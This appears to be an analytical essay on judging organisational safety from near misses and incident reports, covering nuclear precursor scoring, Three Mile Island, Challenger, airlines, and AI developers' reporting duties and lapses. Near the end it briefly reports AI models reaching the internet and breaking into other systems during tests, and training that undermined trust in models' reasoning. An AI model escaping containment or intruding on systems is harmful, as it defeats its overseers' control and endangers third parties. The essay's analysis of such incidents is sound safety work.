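Some safety specialists think the shared-hazard rule is too narrow. In their view, a company that tolerates cluttered stairways will probably also tolerate corroded pipes, because the same managers set the budgets, choose the staff and decide whether to listen to bad news. Clay and colleagues note that poorly managed organisations tend to do many things badly, including quality control and customer service. If so, even a lapse unrelated to a dangerous process could be evidence about how the company runs that process.

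European officials found that management failures had contributed to more than 85 per cent of the major chemical accidents reported to them, according to *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006). In the 1990s, Europe and the United States therefore began legally requiring dangerous plants to have management systems for preventing such accidents, as well as technical safeguards.

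The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Investigators who look hard enough can find a management failure behind almost any accident, and they might have found just as many failures at plants that never had an accident. The figure also concerns the management of dangerous processes, which may be poor even where the management of everyday safety is excellent.

The new laws didn't have the expected results either. OSHA had predicted that its 1992 rule would reduce the risk by 80 per cent within six to ten years. But the first five years of American accident reports under the later environmental rule, from 1995 to 1999, showed no significant trend, and the number of major accidents in Europe stayed roughly constant. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that many companies lack effective management systems, not that such systems fail to prevent accidents. That may be true, but testing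 it requires a way to identify an effective system without checking whether the plant has had an accident.

They propose surveying plants that had reported a major accident and plants that had not, to find out which answers distinguished them. Surveying the plants first and tracking their accidents afterward would be more convincing, since people who have just lived through an explosion may describe their managers differently. To support the idea of a common culture, the same answers would have to predict both everyday injuries and major accidents at plants with similar hazards. The evidence would be stronger still if both kinds of accident became less frequent after new managers took over or an owner reversed a budget cut.

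Some results suggest that everyday accidents and disasters share causes. Bayona and colleagues found that companies with higher injury rates left more of their deadly hazards uncontrolled, and Rose found that less profitable small airlines had both more incidents and more accidents. *Types and sources of fatal and severe non-fatal accidents in industrial maintenance* compares 33 fatal accidents in Finland with severe accidents that injured 90 people. The workers' immediate mistakes differed, but the most common underlying problems in both groups were poor work instructions and defects in the machines' safety equipment. But all the accidents in the Finnish study happened during maintenance, so the shared problems do not show that the same culture causes both slips on the stairs and explosions.

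Longford is a difficult case for the theory. Cost-cutting there affected the engineers, the repairs and the hazard study, yet lost-time injuries fell almost to zero. Esso's managers evidently cared about the kind of safety they measured.

A common culture could also exist but be of little use for forecasting. Suppose a high injury rate is as good a sign of a poor culture as a leak was of carelessness in the earlier example, raising the probability from one in five to one in three. If a poor culture doubles a plant's risk of a disaster from 1 to 2 per cent, the risk is about 1.33 per cent at a plant with a high injury rate and about 1.13 per cent at one with a low rate. Elliott and colleagues would almost certainly have missed a difference that small because they had 53 severe accidents to study.

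## Weighing an incident by the safeguards that remained

A small event can involve the same hazard and safeguards as a disaster without coming close to becoming one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, tries to measure how close each event came, if it looks serious enough, by estimating the probability that it would have gone on to damage the reactor's core.

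This can give a very different answer from counting. Suppose a plant has three pumps, any one of which can cool the reactor in an emergency. Each pump fails once in every hundred times it is needed, independently of the others, so all three fail in one emergency in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

| Pumps already out of order | Chance that an emergency ends in core damage |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
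| One | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1 in 100 |

An event that disables one pump raises the risk of core damage in an emergency from one in a million to one in 10,000. Even a hundred sprained ankles among workers near the pumps would not change that risk.

The risk also depends on how long the pump stays broken. If emergencies happen once a year on average and the pump is broken for a tenth of a year, the chance of an emergency during that time is about 1 in 10. The broken pump therefore adds about 1 in 100,000 to the year's risk of core damage. If an emergency happens while the pump is broken, the risk of core damage is the full 1 in 10,000.

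### From an event report to a probability

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in June 1979, less than three months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the programme works.

Plants must report certain events to the NRC. A contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, reads 100 to 200 of these reports a year and keeps those that describe events such as a loss of outside power, the failure of a safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications. It screens out about 85 per cent. The NRC's analysts then make rough calculations on the rest and drop any event in which the safety equipment was in poor condition but would still have worked.

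For the remaining events, the analysts use a computer model of the plant involved. The model contains event trees, diagrams that start with something going wrong and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Some branches end in core damage. The analysts set the equipment that failed in the event to fail with certainty in the model, and leave everything else at its usual probability of failing. They allow for the chance that the crew would have repaired the fault. They also look for other equipment that was out of order at the same time, because two minor faults can be dangerous together.

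If the event was an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability of core damage given that emergency. If equipment was out of order but not needed at the time, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the fault lasted.

Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011), in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, work through an early case at the Dresden 1 reactor in Illinois. For 360 hours, three of the four sensors that should have shut down the reactor at low water were not working. Analysts expected the kind of emergency that would need the sensors 0.56 times a year, which gives a probability of 0.023 for 360 hours. The automatic shutdown would then certainly have failed. Core damage would have followed if the operator missed the low water level (probability 0.005), or noticed it but the emergency condenser failed to cool the core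 (0.995 × 0.005). The probability of core damage was therefore

0.56 × (360 / 8,760) × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005) ≈ 0.00023

or about 1 in 4,400. If the condenser had been out of order too, it would have been about 1 in 43.

The NRC classes an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, as an important precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For emergencies, the lowest threshold is higher at some plants so that routine shutdowns don't qualify.

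### Ten precursors in a year

Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the first screening ruled out 141 of them, and nine of the other 24 were precursors. Inspectors' findings added a tenth precursor, for which there was no report. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began.

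Some of the precursors were undramatic. At the FitzPatrick plant, a failed gasket caused an oil leak on an emergency diesel generator, and the problem lasted 195 days. At Watts Bar, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled a cooling system while its twin was out for maintenance, which left the plant with neither. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event was not a precursor. Someone counting mistakes would rate the two events as equal, or the one at Watts Bar as worse.

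Even the number of precursors is a poor guide to total risk. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the combined risk.

The count is not quite consistent between plants either. A loss of outside power at South Texas counted with a score of 4 in a million, but a transformer fire at Waterford that scored 6 in a million did not, because the threshold there for an emergency is 18 in a million.

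### The warning from Davis-Besse

The best-known nuclear precursor happened before the programme existed. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was about six months old and running at 9 per cent of full power. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes how a false signal closed a valve and cut off water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open.

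Cooling water now escaped through the valve. The pressure fell until the remaining water was at boiling point, but the gauge that operators used to judge how much water the reactor held rose to its maximum. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators, apparently relying on this gauge, had wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve, and there were no serious consequences.

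On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators again trusted the water gauge, and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This time the leak lasted more than two hours, and the core suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

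Several people had seen the danger. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes how Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, circulated a memo in November 1977 suggesting that the company tell its customers about Davis-Besse. Someone in another department, which trained operators, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing because everything had turned out fine. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the company's head of emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo.

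The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quotes an internal Babcock & Wilcox memo, which warned that if the same event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs power plants, also raised the problem. The President's Commission wrote that the matter "fell between the cracks" inside NRC. Neither NRC nor Babcock & Wilcox warned the plants before the accident.

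The reply to Kelly was based on the event's outcome. But Davis-Besse escaped damage because it was running at low power and the crew found the open valve fairly quickly. The operators' response to the gauge had made things worse, and operators at other plants would probably respond in the same way.

The warning was less clear at the time than it can seem in hindsight. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) later reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. NRC's current list has 28 significant precursors from the start of 1973 to the Three Mile Island accident. The Davis-Besse event scores 1 in 1,000, the lowest score that qualifies as significant, and 22 of the others score higher. One of those 22 happened in April 1978 at the reactor later damaged in the accident.

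The engineers who chose Davis-Besse had worked out how the operators went wrong, which a score does not record. The scores alone would have given them no special reason to choose it.

### Do the scores match the accidents?

If the scores are right, adding them up should give roughly the number of accidents to expect. A hundred events that each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in core damage should produce about one such accident.

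The scores of the 28 significant precursors from 1973 up to the accident add up to about 0.9, and there was one accident. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two events contribute 0.7 of that total: a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to check for air leaks (0.4), and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 (0.3). The scores were also not predictions, because the programme began scoring events only after the accident, and Minarick and Kukielka took many of their failure rates from the same years of operation.

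American power reactors have had 16 significant precursors since the start of 1980, the last in 2002, and no core-damage accidents. The precursors' scores add up to about 0.06. If the scores are right, the chance of no such accident was 94 per cent, but it would still be 54 per cent if every score were ten times too low. The record since 1980 is therefore compatible with scores that are far too low.

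Minarick and Kukielka estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, with Three Mile Island accounting for about half. According to the preface to their report, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

Because real accidents are so rare, statisticians have used simulations to compare formulas for estimating accident rates from precursors. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) is one example. A simulation can show which formula works best under its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true of real reactors.

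It's also unclear whether a plant with more precursors is more likely to have an accident. Davis-Besse has had seven significant precursors, more than any other reactor on the NRC's list, but no core damage. Minarick and Kukielka found no apparent difference between manufacturers in the number of significant precursors, so counting them would not have singled out Babcock & Wilcox. With only one accident to predict, these facts aren't much evidence either way.

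### Safeguards that fail together

The three-pump example assumed that the pumps fail independently, but real safeguards often share a weakness. At the Kewaunee plant in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps. At Turkey Point in 1973, three pumps failed to start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses.

Suppose that, besides the independent failures, a shared fault disables all three pumps in one emergency in 10,000. The chance of losing all three is then about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. About one in a hundred failures of any given pump now comes from the shared fault, so if one pump fails, the chance that the other two will fail as well is about 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 10,000 we would expect if all failures were independent. Until someone has checked the other pumps, a single failure is therefore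 a much more serious warning than it would seem if we assumed independence.

People can share a weakness too. After Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), which advises NRC, asked three of its fellows to calculate how probable the events at Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco had been. The fellows also made an estimate for the Three Mile Island accident, by multiplying four numbers:

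- 0.09 stuck relief valves a year at each Babcock & Wilcox reactor
- a 0.5 chance that the plant had not already blocked off the valve
- a 0.027 chance that the operators would wrongly cut the emergency water
- a 0.125 chance that nobody would close the second valve in time

The result is about 0.00015 a year, or one accident in 6,600 reactor-years. The 0.027 comes from assuming that three people each had a 30 per cent chance of making the mistake, and that all three had to make it independently (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the fellows themselves noted that the operators' procedure called for cutting the flow when the gauge read high. If everyone in the room would have followed it, the 0.027 should be 1, and the estimate rises to one accident in about 180 reactor-years.

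Électricité de France, the French power company, found an even bigger effect. Its estimate of the accident's probability rose from about 3 in 10 million to as much as 6 in 1,000 when it treated the failures as linked by operators' mistakes.

### Accident paths missing from the model

An event tree includes only the accidents that somebody thought of. The fellows first tried to use the trees from a large government study of reactor risk published in 1975, and got "meaningless results". The study had modeled its trees on another manufacturer's reactors, so the trees left out that at Babcock & Wilcox plants the relief valve opened whenever the main water supply to the steam generators failed, which gave it many more chances to stick open.

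The models have improved a great deal since then, but most of those the NRC uses for plants still leave out internal fires and floods, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. *Identification of Fire Modeling Issues Based on an Analysis of Real Events* (Hermann, 2017) warns that precursor analysis may not fully capture how an event could have developed when damage spreads other than through ordinary links between equipment. A fire, for example, can burn through the cables of several otherwise unrelated safety systems.

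A developer that drew an event tree for an AI model escaping from a test would have to anticipate what the model might try, as well as which equipment might break.

### Oil wells and chemical plants

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Cooke and colleagues proposed using the method for offshore drilling. Their simplest event tree starts with the barriers inside the well, which are heavy drilling mud, steel casing, cement and plugs. If one of them fails, tests of the well may reveal the problem in time for the crew to fix it. If they don't, the last safeguard is the blowout preventer, a set of valves that can seal the well. If that fails too, the result is a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas.

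The 126 blowouts at American offshore wells between 1971 and 2006 offered plenty to learn from, though none was nearly as severe as Deepwater Horizon. Of these, 83 ended because sediment sealed the well or the gas ran out. Cement problems contributed to 26 per cent of blowouts up to 1991 and 46 per cent after that, so a faulty cement job would be an obvious event to score.

The regulator already compared companies using an index of accident severity, based on injuries, property damage and other factors. Cooke and colleagues point out that someone slipping off a platform would raise a company's index but provide no information about its risk of a blowout. Judging a refinery by its injury rate has the same problem.

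The main obstacle to their proposal was a lack of information. The NRC oversaw 104 reactors and had inspectors stationed at every plant, while the Gulf of Mexico had about 3,400 active platforms. Oil companies kept the results of equipment tests on site, where government inspectors might see them only once a year. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* now include annual reports on offshore well-control equipment, which provide the sort of data the method requires.

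Petroleum and chemical companies often use a simpler system, the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, which grades process safety events in four tiers:

- Tier 1 is a release of dangerous material that is large or does serious harm, such as a death or a major fire.
- Tier 2 is a smaller release, or one that does less harm.
- Tier 3 covers events that put the safeguards to the test without a release that serious, such as pressure rising beyond a safe limit.
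- Tier 4 covers weaknesses in how the company runs the plant, such as overdue inspections.

The tiers are usually drawn as a pyramid. Unlike Heinrich's triangle, the pyramid leaves out ordinary falls and cuts, and it is closer to Hale's idea of a separate triangle for each kind of event. A company can use it at hundreds of sites without a model of each plant.

The drawback is that the top two tiers depend on how much escaped and what harm it did, not on which safeguards remained. A large spill contained in a walled basin far from any ignition source can rank above a small leak that only luck kept from exploding. Companies can correct for this by investigating how close each event came to disaster, but then they need much of the same information that the NRC needs.

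Even NRC's analysts have incomplete information. Plants usually don't have to file a report when one of several duplicate safety systems fails, and the analysts search at most a year of earlier reports for faults that overlapped with the event. Someone who reads in the news that an AI developer misconfigured a test environment knows far less. The news story may omit how long the mistake lasted, which other safeguards were working, or whether the mistake had disabled any of them.

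## What gets reported, and how organisations respond

Most lapses never make the news. The number of incidents on an organisation's public record is the number that happen, multiplied by the share that somebody notices and the share of those that the organisation discloses. A comparison of two invented AI developers shows how much detection and disclosure can matter.

| | Incidents in a year | Share noticed | Share of those disclosed | Public record |
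|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 80% | 75% | 60 |
| Developer B | 300 | 30% | 20% | 18 |

A's record is more than three times as long as B's, although A had a third as many incidents. If B then cut its incidents to 200, noticed 60 per cent of them and disclosed half of those, its record would grow to 60, the same as A's. Someone who followed B's count from year to year would think B had become much more dangerous, although its incidents had fallen by a third.

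Something similar may have happened at the American mines where reports of near misses, but not of injuries, rose after a death.

### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In the early 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson joined a project on medication errors in hospitals. She expected well-led nursing units to make fewer errors, but the best-led of the eight units appeared to make more than ten times as many as the worst-led, as Robert Sutton recounts in CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003).

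Differences in how ill the patients were did not seem to explain this. When Edmondson allowed for them, the association between good teamwork and errors became slightly stronger. She then had a second researcher, who did not know her results, interview the nurses and watch them work. Nurses in the two units with the most reported errors said it was normal to document mistakes, while those in the two units with hardly any said things like "heads will roll". According to Harvard Magazine, the rate of detected errors rose almost in a straight line with the openness of the unit.

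Edmondson concluded that the better units probably reported more of their errors rather than making more. The study shows that the recorded totals were useless for ranking the units, but it can't show that the better units were safer, because nobody knows how many errors each unit made. Even trained investigators could not count errors that nurses kept to themselves.

Some recorded errors also show that a safeguard worked. When a doctor mistakenly prescribes four times the right dose, the patient gets that dose only if the pharmacist and the nurses all let it through. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that work groups differed considerably in how often someone spoke up and stopped an error.

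Later research supports her explanation but not the idea that good units always have longer lists of reported errors. Lee and Dahinten (2021), in *Psychological Safety as a Mediator*, surveyed 526 nurses in South Korea. Where managers were more inclusive, nurses felt safer speaking up and were more willing to report errors, although the survey measured intentions, not actual reports. But *Systematic review*, on nurses' attitudes to safety, found that four of six studies linked better attitudes to fewer medication errors. Three of the four relied on nurses' own accounts, but in the fourth, units with a better safety culture had fewer errors in their incident records.

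A good culture can raise or lower the number of recorded errors, because it can reduce errors and increase reporting at the same time. Suppose it halves a unit's errors from 100 to 50. If it also raises the share that nurses report from 20 to 60 per cent, recorded errors rise from 20 to 30. If the share instead rises from 80 to 90 per cent, recorded errors fall from 80 to 45. Error counts are therefore a better guide to safety where staff already report nearly all errors.

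### Injuries that never reach the record

Researchers can estimate how many workplace injuries go unrecorded by comparing two lists. Suppose employers' logs contain 60 injuries, insurance claims contain 50, and 30 appear on both. The logs then include 60 per cent of the injuries in the claims. If they include the same share of all injuries, there were 100 in total, and 20 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

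Studies using this method suggest that the main American survey of workplace injuries misses between 25 and 68 per cent of them, depending on the state. The true share may be higher, because serious injuries are more likely than minor ones to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

In a survey of 1,238 employees at 33 organisations, how supervisors enforced safety helped predict how many accidents workers left unreported. Employers may therefore miss different shares of their injuries, which would make comparisons between their records unfair. If workers under lax supervisors report fewer of their accidents, a workplace with fewer recorded accidents may actually be less safe.

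Money can also discourage reporting. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 25 per cent of American manufacturers had schemes that rewarded workers for safety. According to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), 22 per cent had schemes based on injury rates and 14 per cent had schemes based on behaviour, such as reporting near misses, so at least 11 per cent had both.

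Experts told the GAO that rewarding low injury rates, or drug-testing workers after an incident, might discourage them from reporting injuries. Under a reward scheme, a worker who reports a cut hand could cost the whole team a bonus. But the GAO found little definitive research on whether this happens, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012).

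BP's Texas City refinery tied bonuses to low injury rates before the 2005 explosion, according to Business Insurance's *Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting* (2012). Some of the improvement in injury rates that misled BP could therefore have come from injuries going unreported, though the bonuses do not show that anyone at Texas City hid an injury.

### What airlines learned from

A report helps prevent an accident only if somebody acts on it. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used records of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines act on reports. Its statistical model allowed for lasting differences between airlines, so the results do not simply reflect some airlines being safer than others.

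Airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) lists examples of these, including an incapacitated crew member, faulty cockpit displays, poor handling while slowing down on the runway, and false alarms.

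Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives two conditions for learning from a near miss. The event has to fit a category that the airline recognises, and people must know that events in that category have caused accidents before. An airline that learns only when the second condition is met will not learn from the near misses that precede the first accident of a new kind.

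Another possible explanation is that a false alarm contains less information than a fire, so an airline could investigate every false alarm and still have just as many accidents. Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents may also be luck, because a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one. But this would not explain why airlines also improved after accidents at other companies.

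How an airline explains its errors may matter as well. In *Learning From Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that accident rates fell more when an airline's earlier errors had a variety of causes. They think this variety pushed airlines to search more broadly for causes, whereas a simpler pattern would have let them blame the pilot.

Even a complete count of near misses can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month in which surveillance equipment tracked everything that moved on the ground at four airports, so the totals did not depend on anyone choosing to report. Aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and 6 times at Minneapolis. Atlanta had 253,360 interactions between aircraft and Minneapolis had 64,607, so Atlanta's rate per interaction was about 11 per cent lower, a gap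 that chance could easily produce. The university says that these near misses happened 31 per cent more often at Atlanta, but its figures don't support that.

Madsen and colleagues ask whether many close approaches mean that an airport is dangerous or that its controllers are good at handling aircraft close together. Nobody can tell from the count without also knowing what kept the aircraft apart each time, which is what nuclear analysts ask about a precursor.

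### Why a near miss can make people bolder

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to success, others to failure, and others to a near-miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, but rated the manager whose project failed significantly differently.

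In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily judge failure to be less likely. The Babcock & Wilcox employee who dismissed the first memo about Davis-Besse made the same kind of judgement.

One good outcome justifies only a little comfort. For example, a new rocket might be equally likely to have a bad design, which fails on one flight in 10, or a good one, which fails on one in 100. The risk of failure on its first flight is then 5.5 per cent. If it returns safely, the estimate for the next flight should fall only to 5.3 per cent. If it returns safely but with a scorched seal, and bad designs come back that way ten times as often as good ones, the estimate should rise to about 9.2 per cent.

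The description of a near miss also affects how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people became less cautious when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more cautious when they thought of it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise. These were experiments, so the size of the effect in a real control room is uncertain.

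A study of NASA in *What your company can learn from NASA’s tragedies* found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency. This is another reason a safer organisation may record more near misses.

### Accepted deviations at NASA

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past two rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had been finding damage to O-rings for years.

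The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as a case of misconduct, expecting to find managers who knowingly broke the rules, she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives she found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures for making decisions. She uses the term "normalization of deviance" for her explanation, which is that people gradually come to accept departures from a standard as normal because nothing terrible follows.

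The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. The design did not allow for any damage, so the first damaged seal violated it. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle keep flying. After that, they treated similar damage as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. When the shuttle returned safely despite worse damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

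The clearest warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Gas burned past the first O-ring and reached the second. NASA's engineers decided this was not alarming, because the second ring was undamaged and Florida was unlikely to get that cold again. They recognised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but collecting it never became a priority. A month before the Challenger launch, NASA closed the problem in its tracking system.

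The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). They did not have enough data to persuade NASA, and their own managers overruled them. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F (2°C).

In *System Effects*, Vaughan identifies three kinds of signal that reassured people. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by flights with little or none. Others seemed weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. The rest became routine through repetition. Senior reviewers could not easily correct the engineers' judgement because they relied on those engineers for their information.

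Like the airlines, NASA responded badly when danger was ambiguous but well when it was obvious. It grounded the shuttle for problems that clearly threatened to destroy it, such as a cracked fuel duct.

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster before Challenger's last flight, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each launch had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row.

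In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. NASA had come to accept loose foam in much the same way as it had accepted damaged seals. The investigation board found the parallel striking, but its agreement with Vaughan doesn't independently confirm her theory, because she largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

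Both of her main cases also ended in disaster. Shuttles had anomalies on every mission, and NASA accepted many that never destroyed a shuttle. Her work explains how an organisation can overlook a warning, but it doesn't show how often an accepted deviation leads to an accident.

### What a response reveals

A single lapse may be bad luck, but luck explains less of the organisation's response, which takes longer and usually involves more people, who have had time to think. The response also shows whether the organisation corrects its practice to meet its standard or relaxes the standard instead, as NASA did with the O-rings.

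A good response identifies why the lapse happened. The Columbia board found that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the seals and the foam, but never understood why. Anthropic attributed the Claude Code leak to "human error", which is similarly incomplete unless the company also works out why nothing caught the error.

A recurrence of the same fault can be much stronger evidence of carelessness than the original lapse. Suppose careful and careless developers are equally likely to have a leak, so a first leak is no evidence of carelessness. Suppose also that, after a leak, the same fault recurs within a year at 5 per cent of careful developers and 25 per cent of careless ones. A recurrence is then five times as likely at a careless developer. If the initial probability that a developer is careless is 20 per cent, a recurrence raises it to 56 per cent, while a year without one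 lowers it only to about 16 per cent.

An organisation's response to a minor incident is usually more informative than its response to a serious one, because nearly every organisation investigates a disaster but none has to investigate a false alarm.

Announcements of reform are weaker evidence than they look, because an organisation may not carry out the reforms fully or keep them. NASA promised reforms after the Challenger accident in 1986. The presidential commission had told it to create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. According to Vaughan, NASA created the office without that authority and later undid some of the reforms it had made.

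### What AI developers must report

Laws on AI incidents mainly affect what share of incidents developers disclose. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission's voluntary code sets specific deadlines for these reports.

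| | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports from the office |
| European Union, code | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No automatic publication of incident reports |

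The European reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the loss of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit could in principle uncover problems that a developer missed or chose not to report.

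Short reporting deadlines do little for incidents that nobody notices, because the time limit starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore comply with the law and report almost nothing. California's whistleblower protections help in a different case, when employees know about a danger and the company keeps quiet.

The thresholds also exclude most of the events this inquiry covers. A source code leak would normally fall below all of them, as would a training mistake that makes a model's written reasoning less trustworthy, or a test machine wrongly connected to the internet for a week without consequences. In California, even a model that broke into another company's computers during a test could fall below the threshold if it hurt nobody, did limited damage and did not deceive its developer. In Europe, that would depend on how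 serious the breach was.

Under the European code, developers are asked to give information on near misses only when they report a serious incident. Researchers were able to study precursors in mining and nuclear power because the law there requires operators to report specific dangerous events, whatever their outcome. An equivalent rule for AI might require developers to report any containment failure during a test.

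### What system cards add

Much of what outsiders know about smaller problems comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. These reports are no longer purely voluntary, because California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But it does not require them to list their mistakes, so each developer decides how much to disclose.

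The number of mistakes a developer reports depends partly on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought, and Redwood Research could criticise the company's processes because Anthropic had looked for the errors and disclosed them. A developer that made the same mistake and never checked would have nothing to disclose, and would look better. Similarly, Anthropic found its four cases of models reaching the internet only because it searched its records for them. System cards give rates of unwanted behaviour in test runs, but these also depend on how hard the testers tried to provoke it.

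If critics treat every admission as proof of carelessness, they give developers an incentive to underreport problems, much as a bonus for low injury rates discourages reporting injuries. A developer can also describe many small problems in detail and leave out a serious one, so a long system card is not proof of safety.

Outsiders can partly correct for this by asking every developer the same question. If a company says it searched its training records for a particular error and found none, that is evidence of safety, especially if it explains how it searched. A company that says nothing may have worked carefully, missed an error or concealed one.

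Some lapses become public without the developer's consent. Anyone who downloaded the faulty release of Claude Code could find the source code in it, so Anthropic could not have kept the leak quiet. Such lapses are easier to compare between companies than those a company chooses to disclose, although more people inspect a famous developer's products and will find more of its mistakes.

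## Publicly visible mistakes at AI developers

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers accidentally published private files, left databases and access keys publicly accessible, let intruders in through other companies' software, and made errors in their own safety work. People caused these problems, whereas AI models carried out the break-ins described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Most of the mistakes did not weaken any protection against a serious safety failure, but a few did, and some of those got little attention.

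### Files, databases and keys left open

Five days before the Claude Code leak, Fortune told Anthropic that anyone with some technical knowledge could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the system storing material for Anthropic's website made every file public unless somebody marked it private. Many of the files were leftover images and logos, but others described an unreleased model, later named Mythos, and a retreat for chief executives. Anthropic blamed "human error" and said the files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

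The Claude Code leak required two mistakes. Axios reports that an update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. People could then download the archive because it didn't require a login. According to Scientific American, developers who read the code found that it scans users' messages for signs of frustration and can remove references to Anthropic from work the tool does in public projects. These features were product decisions, so they aren't evidence of carelessness.

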